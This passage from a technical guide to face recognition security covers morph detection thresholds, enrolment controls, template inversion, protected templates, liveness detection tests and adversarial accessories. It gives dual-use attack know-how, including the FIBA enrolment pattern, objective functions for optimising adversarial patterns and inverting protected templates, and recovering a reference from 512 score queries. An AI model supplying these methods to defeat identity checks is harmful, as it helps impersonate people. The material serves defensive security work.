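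| Detector | Morphs detected | False alarm rate | Morphs found | False alarms | Flagged photos per morph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MAD, familiar morphing tool, best case | 100% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 101 |
| S-MAD, unfamiliar tool | below 40% | 1% | fewer than 40 | 10,000 | more than 250 |
| D-MAD, a leading program in May 2026 | 72% | 1% | 72 | 10,000 | 140 |
| 1:N search, renewals with several earlier photos | 83% | 0.1% | 83 | 1,000 | 13 |
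| 1:N search, new applicants | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate here. Experts at a 2025 workshop of the European Association for Biometrics considered it workable to miss 2% of morphs and falsely flag 2% of genuine photos. The best programs are approaching those rates on low-quality morphs. In this office, a detector with those error rates would find 98 morphs but raise 20,000 false alarms.

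An alarm is more useful when combined with other evidence. The leading D-MAD program flags 72% of morphs and 1% of genuine photos, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a photo is a morph by 72. In this office, that raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 139. If the application also has an unrelated warning sign that is ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest applicants, the odds rise to about 1 in 14. The detector could therefore help an experienced investigator, even though nearly all its alarms are false.

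Human reviewers can also accept morphs that the detector flagged. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented, untrained people accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as photos of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved the result by only 10%, and other studies found no advantage for people who check faces for a living. If reviewers judged the 72 flagged morphs by eye and did no better than untrained people, they would catch about 24. However, Ong-de Jong (2025) reports in *The iMARS Project* that training significantly reduces errors. iMARS, an EU research project on manipulated passport photos, ran courses that were longer than a short explanation, which may account for the difference.

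Reviewers should therefore do more than look at the photo. When an application is flagged, Ngan and Grother advise reviewers to look for visible artefacts and check the file's metadata, then compare the photo with all earlier ones. If suspicion remains, the office should reject the photo, keep it as evidence and require a new one taken at a trusted place.

One recommended check at a border is to take a second, better photo of the traveller and compare three pairs: passport and first live photo, passport and second live photo, and the two live photos. For a genuine passport, the similarity should rise in this order. If the better photo still matches a recent passport unusually badly, the passport may contain a morph, but ageing, injury or plastic surgery can also cause a poor match.

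### Setting the threshold from the review capacity

A passport office can work backwards from the number of cases its staff can investigate. Nearly all alarms are false, so the affordable false alarm rate is approximately

false alarm rate = reviews per day / applications per day

One million applications a year are about 4,000 per working day. If the staff can investigate 12 cases a day, the office can afford a false alarm rate of 12 / 4,000, or 0.3%. This happens to be the rate at which NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026, compares detectors. (NIST now calls this rate BSCER, and the share of morphs missed MACER.)

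The office can then set the threshold in three steps:

1. Run the detector on 10,000 recent applications and sort them by score. At one morph per 10,000 applications, it doesn't matter that some of these photos may be morphs.
2. Set the threshold so that 30 of the 10,000 photos are above it.
3. Run the detector on a separate set of known morphs, including some from tools that the supplier did not use for training, and count how many are above the threshold.

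The third step shows how many morphs the detector finds at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If it finds too few, the office needs more reviewers or a different detector. A supplier's figure for a 1% false alarm rate can't replace this measurement, because the detector will find fewer morphs at 0.3%.

The 30 photos are a small sample, so the true average could be between about 8 and 16 alarms a day. The number also varies from day to day, so the staff would have too many cases on almost half of all days if the average is 12, and on about 6% of days if it is 8. The office should check the threshold again whenever the photos change, for example when it stops accepting paper prints.

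A false alarm can also take little work to resolve. If a remote enrolment service sends flagged applicants to an office for a new photo, no one has to investigate them, so the service can set a lower threshold for flagging. Ngan and Grother suggest this where applicants can easily reach an office.

One suggestion for automatic border gates is to make the matcher less strict to compensate for the morph detector's extra rejections. This seems a bad trade-off, because a looser matcher accepts more impostors and more of the morphs that the detector misses. Another suggestion, to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take all photos under supervision, does not have this drawback.

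### Enrolling with a pattern on the face

An attacker can also exploit enrolment without a morph or a false name. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* presents one such method, the facial identity backdoor attack (FIBA). One person enrols under their own name while wearing a printed pattern, and anyone who later wears the same pattern matches that person's reference. The result resembles an All-to-One backdoor but requires no tampering with the model.

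The attack works because extractors rely heavily on a small part of the face. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of photos of different people and covered the same area in both. Covering the eyes and nose made the extractor's outputs for the two people much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A pattern over the eyes therefore hides much of what distinguishes people and gives them a strong common feature.

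The researchers searched for a pattern p that maximises the average similarity

average of cos( f(v with p), f(xᵢ with p) )

Here f is the extractor, v is the face of the person who enrols, and the xᵢ are about 50 faces of unrelated people. The method does not require photos of the attackers, so the person who enrols can pass the pattern to strangers. An ordinary adversarial example worn in front of the camera has to match a clean reference, f(v), which is harder. The researchers also made the pattern robust to printing and changes in lighting, and tried to keep liveness checks from detecting it.

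They optimised the pattern on one extractor and tested it on five others. Between 92% and almost 100% of faces with the pattern matched the reference, compared with less than 1% of faces without it. When the attacker wore a pattern but the reference was clean, the success rate on the same five extractors ranged from 0.2% to 85%. A clean reference therefore removes most of the advantage, which makes enrolment the best place to stop this attack.

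In physical tests, five volunteers enrolled with their patterns and five others wore printed copies, which gave 25 pairs. Two commercial recognition services accepted 24 of the 25 pairs, and three others accepted 14, 8 and 2. The researchers also tested three access terminals with liveness detection, allowing up to three attempts. One terminal accepted all 25 pairs and another accepted 5. The paper reports the third terminal's result as both 13 of 25 and 42%, which do not agree. When the attackers also wore a medical face mask, all three terminals accepted all 25 pairs, because the mask hid most of the real face that was still visible.

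These percentages are rough because the test included only ten people. Le Roux and colleagues tried a similar attack in complete pipelines and it usually failed, so its success depends heavily on the other components.

Retraining the extractor did not solve the problem. The researchers trained one to tell faces apart even when they share a disturbance, which at first weakened the pattern's effect. With further training, the extractor's ordinary accuracy collapsed and the protection was lost. The researchers recommend better checks at enrolment, a second factor such as a PIN, and asking users to take off face masks.

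### Controls and the attacks they stop

No control stops all three attacks. The table assumes that the staff are honest, except in the last row.

| Control | False name | Morph | Pattern worn at enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo taken under supervision | No | Yes | Only if staff reject covered faces |
| Rejecting covered faces | No | No | Yes, if the covering is noticeable |
| Image quality check | No | No | Sometimes |
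| 1:N search for duplicates | If the applicant is already enrolled under another name | Some, mainly at renewals | No |
| Document check | Forged or altered documents | No | No |
| Two-person approval | If a dishonest employee helps | If a dishonest employee helps | If a dishonest employee helps |

**Taking photos under supervision** is the most effective control against morphs, because applicants never have a chance to submit an edited picture. Under a law the German government adopted in 2020, applicants must have their passport photo taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. The rules took effect in 2025. By that autumn, the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei had installed its photo terminals at about 5,500 locations. The terminals pick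 the best image from a one-second video and include PAD, so an applicant can't simply hold a morph up to the camera. BSI certifies such devices, and the rules require that staff can observe them at all times.

The German system still has gaps. In August 2025, only about half of the photos came from devices on site. The rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud. If any of the scans were made from prints that applicants brought, the old weakness remains. Photographers have also become insiders in the sense used here, since a dishonest one could send a morph. Ngan and Grother recommend that photographers be trained and vetted, and that they send photos directly to the authority over a secure connection.

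Supervision also does nothing about morphs in existing passports. Many countries issue passports for ten years, so a morph accepted in early 2025 could still work in 2035. Border agencies will need D-MAD for at least that long, or they can check fingerprints where the passport contains them. Authorities usually take fingerprints in person, so the chip holds only the applicant's fingerprints, which the other person in the morph can't match.

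When applicants enrol from home, nobody supervises the camera, so an attacker might feed in false video. Ngan and Grother accept secure apps with presentation attack detection (PAD) and injection detection as a less trustworthy alternative. Ong-de Jong recommends avoiding mobile enrolment for identity documents until the technology is mature.

**Rejecting covered faces.** Staff should ask people to remove glasses, face masks, stickers and anything else that covers part of the face, especially around the eyes. This stops FIBA and makes it harder to enrol with the trigger of a planted backdoor. It adds almost no work at a counter, but many offices and universities let people upload their own photo. They would need software that detects patches, or a person to check every upload, and neither is likely to detect a trigger made of ordinary make-up.

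**Image quality checks.** Software can check whether a photo is sharp and evenly lit, and whether the person faces the camera with open eyes. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines such measures, and BSI provides free software for them, OFIQ. Busch (2025), in *Biometric Research in Darmstadt*, stresses that applicants need to learn what is wrong with a photo, which an overall score doesn't show. He lists motion blur as a missing measure and differences between skin tones as an open question. In an earlier NIST test of seven such programs on 20 measures, each did well on some and badly on others, as Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports.

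Good reference images reduce both kinds of matching error, but a careful morph easily passes a quality check because it is a sharp, well-lit portrait. Prince suspects that the people behind the Australian pictures merged the faces partly to pass the quality check.

**Searching for duplicates.** Before storing a new reference, the operator searches for the same face among all existing references. This finds people who try to enrol under a second name, and at renewals it can also flag some morphs. In a company with 2,000 employees and an FMR of one in a million, a search has only a 0.2% chance of a false match. False matches are much more common in national databases. The US State Department's contractor held roughly 360 million face templates in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification*. Even with an FMR of one in 100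 million, a search there would return 3.6 false matches on average. To keep the average at 0.01, the operator would need an FMR of one in 36 billion. A large office therefore has to limit how many candidates its staff review, and will miss some duplicates. Twins will cause false alarms at any practical threshold.

**Document checks.** The operator should read the photo and name from the passport's chip and verify the signature, which shows that nobody has changed the data since the passport was issued. A photograph of the printed page is much weaker evidence. In Australia, some agents put their own photo over the one on a passport without a readable chip, then took a live picture of themselves. The two pictures matched, but neither showed the traveller. Reading the chip prevents this attack, but it doesn't stop someone from using a genuine passport that contains a morph. If the operator stores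 the chip photo as its reference, it stores the morph too. To reduce this risk, it can compare a supervised live photo with the chip photo using D-MAD, then store the live photo instead.

**Two-person approval.** A dishonest employee can skip any of these checks, so the system should store a reference only after a second employee has approved it. The approver needs to see the original capture and the document data, because a fraudulent record with a name and a face looks just like a genuine one. The system should choose the approver at random so that two accomplices can't approve each other's cases. If one employee in 100 is corrupt, a corrupt clerk will get a corrupt approver only about once in 100 attempts and will risk discovery in each of the others. This protection works only if approvers examine each case, which they are less likely to do when there are hundreds a day.

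## Protecting the stored references and the data behind the model

Careful enrolment stores the right face under the right name, but it doesn't protect the reference afterwards. An intruder or a dishonest administrator who can read the database can steal faces from it, or change whom the system recognises if they can write to it.

### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

Many operators store embeddings instead of photos and regard the embeddings as anonymous. According to *DiffMI* (2025), operators often leave them unencrypted for this reason, and many commercial services pass embeddings or similarity scores to their customers' software. But a neural network can reconstruct a face from an embedding, an attack known as template inversion.

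Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, made this attack possible with little computation. They started with a public generator, trained on 42 million images, that draws a face from an embedding. The generator works with embeddings from only one extractor, so they trained an adapter to convert embeddings from other extractors. The adapter is a single linear layer, like the one Unnervik and colleagues use to detect backdoors. The attacker needs a stolen embedding and a working copy of the extractor that produced it, but not the extractor's weights. Training the adapter on 10,000 unnamed photos took about six seconds on one graphics card, and more photos hardly improved it. Once trained, the adapter works for every embedding in the stolen database.

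The researchers fed the reconstructed faces into six extractors, each with its threshold set to accept one stranger in 1,000. The table shows the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In the last column, the embeddings came from a system using ArcFace, and the attacker tried to enter a different system where the same person was enrolled.

| Extractor | Genuine photos accepted | Reconstructed faces accepted, embedding stolen from the same system | Reconstructed faces accepted, embedding stolen from the ArcFace system |
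|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.4% | 95.7% | – |
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 67.1% | 52.5% |

The extractors that rejected many reconstructions also rejected many genuine photos, so their lower acceptance rates for reconstructions don't indicate better protection. Four of the six extractors accepted reconstructions of their own embeddings more often than genuine photos, probably because a reconstruction is made from the stored reference, while a new photo differs from it in pose and lighting.

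A second system usually holds a different photo of the person, which makes the attack harder. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, measured this separately with their own generator. At the same false match rate, 99.9% of faces reconstructed from ArcFace embeddings matched the original photo and 95.1% matched other photos of the same person. With an extractor that was not used to train the generator, 94.1% still matched other photos. But on AgeDB, a dataset of celebrities photographed at very different ages, only 33% matched other photos, and only 25% did with the extractor not used in training. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues reached 68% to 81% on other extractors with AgeDB, using a different test protocol. It is therefore unclear how well the attack works on people whose appearance has changed.

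Both groups submitted the faces as image files, so no PAD network could reject them. An attacker would still have to get the face past a camera or inject it behind one. Researchers have also tried reconstructed faces in presentation attacks, as Biometric Update's *New research explores AI manipulation attacks on face biometric systems* reports.

### Writing to the database

*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) notes that changing a reference directly requires compromising the device that stores it. The paper is mainly about a way to avoid this step by exploiting systems that update references automatically. An attacker who has changed the reference to match their own face needs no disguise. Presentation attack detection (PAD) does not help, since a live person is in front of the camera.

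*Security in biometric systems* distinguishes three attacker aims: taking over an existing user's record, registering an unauthorised user, and locking someone out. If the attacker overwrites Alice's reference, the system rejects Alice, who will probably complain. Registering a new user avoids this because no existing user is rejected. In a system that searches all references, one extra record among thousands is enough to let the attacker in.

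The attacker could also store the average of their own embedding and Alice's. Both people would usually match it, as with the ideal morph in the enrolment calculation. Alice would notice nothing, and a morph detector would have no photo to examine.

Encrypting the stored references does not prevent an intruder from replacing them. If the encryption key is public, the intruder can encrypt a reference of their own and store it. The enrolment service should therefore sign each record, and the matcher should check the signature before every comparison. The signature has to cover the name and the reference together. Otherwise an attacker could enrol normally and copy their own signed reference into another person's record. The signature should also cover a version number that the matcher can check against a separate list, so that nobody can restore an old record. Signatures don't reveal deleted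 records, which matters for a watchlist, so the operator should also compare the database regularly with a separate log of enrolments.

### Why nobody can reset a face

Stored faces can't be protected the way passwords are. A well-run website stores only hashes of its users' passwords, and if the hashes leak, the users choose new passwords. But two photos of one person never give exactly the same embedding, so their hashes would differ and the system would reject everyone. The person also can't choose a new face. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, report that even for people enrolled as children, the accuracy of the best matchers begins to drop only after 10 to 12 years, so a leaked face could be useful to an attacker for a decade or more.

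ISO/IEC 24745 sets three main requirements for stored references. A reference must be irreversible, so that nobody can reconstruct the face from it. It must be unlinkable, so that someone with two databases can't tell which references belong to the same person. It must also be renewable, so that the operator can cancel a reference and make a new one from the same face. Busch adds that the protection should not make recognition less accurate.

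Renewing a stored reference works only against an attacker who still depends on the old one. The matcher will no longer accept a stolen copy of the old reference, and if the references are unlinkable, the thief can't connect that copy with the new one. But if the thief has already reconstructed the person's face, the reconstruction will also match the new reference, which has to match the same person.

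*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes that, after a leak, the operator train a new, equally accurate extractor and enrol people again with it. Old and new embeddings are not directly comparable, but the results of Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues suggest that a face reconstructed from an old embedding would often pass verification with the new extractor.

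Renewal also can't undo what a leak has revealed about who was enrolled. When NATO troops withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021, they left behind face, iris and fingerprint records that came under Taliban control. Busch describes the fear that these records will identify Afghans who worked for the coalition.

### Transformed embeddings

One way to meet the three requirements is to scramble each embedding with a key and store only the result. PolyProtect, a method of this kind, takes the numbers of the embedding five at a time and turns each group into one number. The key consists of five whole numbers between −50 and 50, which serve as coefficients, and the exponents 1 to 5 in some order. With one possible key, the first number of the protected reference would be

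p₁ = 12v₁³ − 7v₂ + 30v₃⁵ + 5v₄² − 41v₅⁴

Here v₁ to v₅ are the first five numbers of the embedding. The same formula turns the next group into p₂, and so on, until the 512 numbers have become 103. At verification, the system transforms the new embedding with the claimed person's key and compares the result with the stored reference by cosine similarity. To renew a reference, the operator chooses a new key. If the original embedding no longer exists, as the method intends, the person also has to provide a new photo.

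Groups can overlap, which leaves more numbers in the protected reference, up to 508. More overlap generally improves recognition but makes inversion easier.

Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, found that accuracy depends on whether all embeddings are brought into the same range before the transformation. On phone images of 70 people, one extractor rejected 0.3% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000. After the transformation, it rejected between 7.9% and 49.3%, depending on the overlap, because the powers exaggerated small differences between images of the same person. When the embeddings were first brought into the same range, the rate returned to 0.3% at every overlap.

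The test was somewhat easy because comparisons between different people also used different keys. A real system that keeps the keys on a server would use Alice's key to check an impostor who claims to be Alice. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) predicts that accuracy will fall when both sides of a comparison use the same key.

Separate keys also prevent a search for people who enrol twice, because the protected references of one person no longer resemble each other, as unlinkability requires. Aid agencies need such searches to stop people from collecting aid twice. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, therefore tested one shared key for everybody and found that inversion still failed with suitable keys. But a shared key makes the references within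 that database linkable, and if it leaks, the operator has to renew them all at once.

### Attacks on transformed embeddings

PolyProtect is irreversible in theory because its equations don't determine the exact embedding. Without overlap, the attacker has 103 equations for 512 unknown numbers, and infinitely many embeddings satisfy them. However, an attacker needs only an embedding close enough to match. With the stolen key and reference, a computer can guess an embedding, transform it with the key, compare the result with the reference and adjust the guess until the two agree.

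The original evaluation of PolyProtect included this attack, using a program that minimised the ordinary distance between the two results. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues minimised the angle between them instead and recovered embeddings noticeably closer to the originals. Matchers compare only directions, so the attacker does not need to recover the embedding's length.

As a repair, the researchers attack each new reference before storing it. If the attack succeeds, even by a very lenient standard, they choose another key and try again. The remaining references were much harder to invert, but with the largest overlap, the method couldn't find a suitable key for everyone. The researchers tested the keys with the same attack they had used to choose them, changing only the starting guesses. An adaptive attacker would look for a better program, and a small change has already made the attack on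 PolyProtect more effective once.

Fuzzy extractors are the closest equivalent of password hashing for faces. At enrolment, the system uses the embedding to compute a secret value, along with helper data that corrects small differences in later embeddings. Any later embedding that is close enough gives the same value, while a stranger's gives a different one. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) shows that the helper data in existing schemes of the kind suited to face embeddings leaks information about the face. The attack it describes succeeded in over 60% of cases. The paper also proposes a new scheme, whose security proof depends on assumptions about how unpredictable face embeddings are.

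If everything needed for a comparison leaks, even a perfect protection scheme can't stop the thief from privately running unlimited comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, a collection of a million photos of strangers should contain about one that matches a given reference. That photo gives the thief a face that the system accepts, though it doesn't reveal the victim's real face. Common passwords have the same weakness, but a user can replace them with better ones.

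### Comparing encrypted embeddings

Ordinary encryption protects a stored embedding but not one in use, because the matcher has to decrypt it first. Homomorphic encryption lets the matcher add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The cosine similarity of two 512-dimensional embeddings scaled to length 1 is the sum of 512 products, so the matcher can compute it in encrypted form.

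The system typically encrypts each reference at enrolment and each new embedding at verification. The matcher computes an encrypted score and sends it to a separate key server, which decrypts only the score and decides whether the faces match. A thief who steals the database without the key can't reconstruct any faces. Good schemes mix in random numbers so that two encryptions of the same embedding look unrelated. To renew the references, the key holder can re-encrypt the whole database with a new key, without anyone having to return for a new photo.

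The method reduces accuracy only slightly, but it slows the comparison. In the experiments of *CipherFace* (2025), the encrypted comparison took 29 milliseconds with one of the tested models, and encryption and decryption took about 9 more. This is fast enough for verification, but a search of one million references at that speed would take about eight hours. *IDFace* (2025) changes how embeddings are represented and packed, and reports a search of one million encrypted references in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search. Many earlier methods were hundreds of times slower than unprotected systems.

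Protecting the encryption key is harder than encrypting the database. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, encryption gives no security if the key leaks together with the database. Keeping the key on a server in another building, under another administrator, makes this less likely. The PolyProtect researchers rejected homomorphic encryption for aid distribution partly because nobody can guarantee safe storage of the key in a crisis area.

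### Storing the reference with its owner

The operator can also avoid a central database by storing each reference on the person's own phone, card or passport. A thief then has to steal the references one by one. The operator must delete all central copies, including backups, because a thief could steal every reference in them at once.

A passport reader copies the photo from the chip and compares it outside the document. A phone or a suitable card can do the comparison itself, so the reference never leaves the device. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes such a card, which stores only 64 or 128 bits per person and returns only a decision. Each bit records the sign of one value in a compressed and rotated embedding. To renew the reference, the operator changes the rotation and enrols the person again.

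Such short references make recognition much less accurate. In a test with 412 images of 55 people, the 64-bit version accepted only 71% of genuine comparisons at a false match rate of one in 1,000, and the 128-bit version accepted 66%. More bits should not make recognition worse, so the difference is probably due to chance in a small test. Phones have room for full embeddings, so they don't need this compression.

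Storing each reference with its owner works for verification, but not for a watchlist or a search for duplicates. The system also has to check a signature on the reference, or an attacker could present a home-made card with their own face and Alice's name.

| Protection | What a thief needs to recover faces | How the operator renews a reference | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed embedding | The reference, its key and a successful inversion attack | New key, usually with a new photo | A key for each person, or a shared key if the operator wants to find duplicates |
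| Homomorphic encryption | The database and the decryption key | New encryption without the person's help | Slower comparisons and a separate key server |
| Own phone, card or document | Access to each device separately | New enrolment on the device | No central search, and replacement of lost devices |

### What the model reveals about its training faces

Deleting the training images doesn't remove every trace of them, because the model learned from them. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular image, or any image of a particular person, was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training faces from the model. (Prabhakar and colleagues also use "model inversion" for the reconstruction of enrolled faces from stolen embeddings.)

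The best-known versions of both attacks target classifiers. A classifier often gives higher confidence scores to images it was trained on, and an attacker can search for an image that gives the highest score for "Alice". A finished extractor doesn't output a score for each person. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) explains that attackers have to rely on the embeddings instead. Because of large-margin training, embeddings of different photos of the same person may be more similar to each other if that person was in the training data.

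*Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) describes an attack that compares the values an image produces inside the network with statistics that the network stored during training, and then tries to reconstruct training faces. The attacker needs the network's weights, which a customer or an insider may have.

The evidence that attackers can identify who was in a modern extractor's training data is much weaker than the evidence for template inversion. Researchers have shown that training can leave measurable traces, but a good extractor behaves almost the same way on strangers as on the people it was trained on, so an attacker has little to measure. The results are also hard to use when few of the people tested were in the training data. If one person in 1,000 is in the data, and a test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else,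 fewer than 2% of the people it flags would be in the data. The test would be more useful to an auditor who already suspects that a supplier used a certain dataset and can check hundreds of people from it at once.

The last layer used in training holds a direction for each person in the training data, so it is practically a database of references. Template inversion should work on it too. Removing this layer has no downside, so suppliers should do it before delivery, and buyers should check that they have.

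### Limiting the returned scores

An attacker without access to the database can still exploit a system that returns similarity scores by changing an image slightly, keeping the change if the score rises, and repeating this until the image matches. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) makes this search easier by building faces from a limited number of components, which leaves fewer values to adjust.

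The danger is greater if the system accepts embeddings as well as images. Each exact score then gives one linear equation for the 512 numbers of the reference, so 512 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all of them. This would also work against encrypted references if an intruder could get scores from the key server.

Returning only "match" or "no match" removes most of this information. A score with four decimal places can carry about 13 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the answer for a random stranger's face is almost always no, so it carries only about 0.01 bits on average. These figures are theoretical, and an attacker who starts with an accepted photo of the victim learns more from each answer. The operator should therefore also limit attempts, and keep the exact scores in a protected log for setting thresholds and investigating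 incidents. These measures don't help once someone has stolen the embeddings or the model, because the thief can then calculate the scores without querying the system.

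## Detecting fake faces and adversarial accessories at the camera

An attacker who can't access the database or the model can still attack the system at the camera, in two quite different ways.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera an imitation of an enrolled person, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. The extractor works as intended when it matches a good imitation to that person, so only presentation attack detection (PAD) can stop the attack. An adversarial accessory is a pattern that a living person wears, for example on glasses, a sticker or a face mask. It makes the extractor produce an embedding that is closer to somebody else's reference or further from the wearer's own. PAD can correctly accept the wearer, since a live person is there.

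*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) defines presentation attacks broadly enough to cover both fake faces and adversarial accessories. A supplier can therefore claim protection against "presentation attacks" after testing only photos and masks, so a buyer should ask about accessories separately.

### How PAD recognises an imitation

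Photos are the most critical type of fake face, according to Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, because anyone can copy a face from social media and print it cheaply. A video adds blinking and other movement. Making a realistic mask usually takes several photos from different angles, as well as more skill and money.

Without presentation attack detection (PAD), the simplest fakes work best. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that in most earlier studies, matchers accepted over 90% of printed faces and faces shown on screens, and that more accurate matchers seem to be more vulnerable. Silicone masks of eight people were less successful against two commercial systems, which rejected them when set to accept one stranger in 10,000.

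PAD systems look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Texture.** A print has ink dots and a limited range of colours, and a screen has a pixel grid that can produce wavy patterns in the camera image. A neural network learns such traces from examples.
- **Depth and infrared.** A depth sensor measures whether the nose is closer than the ears. An infrared camera shows how a surface reflects light that people can't see. Many screens look almost black to it.
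- **Pulse.** Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. A program averages the colour of the cheeks in every frame and looks for a rhythm between about 42 and 180 beats a minute. A five-second video can only separate rhythms about 12 beats a minute apart, so the method needs several seconds of steady, well-lit video.
- **Movement.** The eyes blink, and when the head turns, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears. A flat photo moves as one piece.
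- **Challenge and response.** The system tells the user to make random movements. If it picks three in a row from four possible movements, a prerecorded video has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence.

Each kind of evidence fails against some fakes. A photo with holes cut for the eyes and mouth can pass a blink test, and depth doesn't help detect a face-shaped mask. The table compares each kind of evidence with what a person wearing an accessory presents.

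| Evidence | Photo or screen | Realistic mask | Living person with a printed accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Traces of printing or pixels | Depends on the material | Normal except on the accessory |
| Depth | Flat | Shaped like a face | Shaped like a face |
| Infrared | Often unlike skin | Depends on the material | Normal except on the accessory |
| Pulse | None in a photo, but a video may contain one | None where the mask covers the skin | Normal on uncovered skin |
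| Challenge and response | Usually fails | Wearer can respond | Wearer can respond |

Only texture and infrared give much chance of detecting the accessory, and only if the PAD network flags a small printed area. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In the tests by Le Roux and colleagues, one PAD network rejected about four fifths of faces with a digitally pasted patch, but many people holding a real sticky note got through. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, also describes flat accessories as easier for PAD to detect, and reports that a three-dimensional adversarial mesh evaded four commercial PAD services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), attackers can 3D-print such a mesh and wear it on the face. The mesh combines the two attacks, because it has the depth of a mask and a surface designed to mislead the extractor.

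The PAD component usually contains a neural network, so an attacker can design a pattern to mislead it too. *Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (2022) cites one attack on PAD models with a success rate of up to 100%.

### How well commercial PAD works

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial PAD at a facility in Maryland. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) included six active systems, which require the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which analyse an ordinary picture or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems but only one of the passive systems met the requirement for missed attacks. The table shows three of the better results.

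| System | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, Paravision | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Active, Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Active, anonymous in the results | 0% | about 6% |

The active system from Idemia took 23 seconds per user on average, compared with a running time of 2.3 seconds for Paravision's software.

A system that stops difficult attacks can still miss easy ones. DHS divides attacks into classes A, B and C, with C needing the most effort and equipment. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* quotes Aware as saying that its passive system blocked every class C attack. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the requirement for missed attacks, so Aware's probably let through too many of the simpler ones. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD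 scores in DHS evaluation* reports that a passive system from ID R&D detected every attack in an earlier DHS test.

Lighting and phone models also matter. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The suppliers had set their systems to flag 1% of genuine users. The team counted how many systems flagged fewer than 3% of them on every phone, and used a statistical model to estimate the error rate of a typical system.

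| Condition | Systems below 3% on every phone | Genuine users flagged by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guide the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Similar brightness, app takes the picture automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff guide the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system flagged no users in office light. In low light it flagged 66% of users with an iPhone 14, 38% with a Google Pixel 7 and 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study did not measure attacks, but an operator who receives complaints from two thirds of iPhone 14 users will be tempted to loosen the PAD setting.

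A new mask material or camera can also leave traces that were missing from the training data. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a review, lists unfamiliar and AI-generated fakes among the open problems. NIST found that morph detection performed much worse on morphs made with unfamiliar tools. For commercial PAD products, the size of the drop is hard to establish because outsiders don't know which attacks and phones the suppliers trained on. Public datasets don't settle the question because, as Howard and colleagues point out, developers can train on them. An operator should therefore test PAD with its users' phones and with some attack objects the supplier has never seen.

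### Finding a pattern by optimisation

The maker of an adversarial accessory has to find a pattern p that changes the similarity between two embeddings. Let x be the wearer's face, f the extractor and r a stored reference. To impersonate a victim, the attacker looks for the pattern that maximises

cos( f(x with p), r of the victim )

To avoid recognition, the attacker minimises

cos( f(x with p), r of the wearer )

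The pattern can change only the pixels that the accessory covers. An attacker who has the extractor's weights can calculate how a small change to each of these pixels would affect the similarity. The attacker then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats this many times. Training a network works in much the same way, but it changes the weights instead of the picture.

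Impersonating someone is usually harder than hiding. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04, to any reference, far below a threshold of 0.28. A pattern that only disturbs the embedding may therefore be enough to hide the wearer, but it almost never produces a match with a chosen victim.

### What printing, lighting and pose add

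The formulas above describe one digital image. A real accessory has to work when the wearer turns their head or the light changes, so the attacker optimises an average instead:

average over t of cos( f( t(x with p) ), r )

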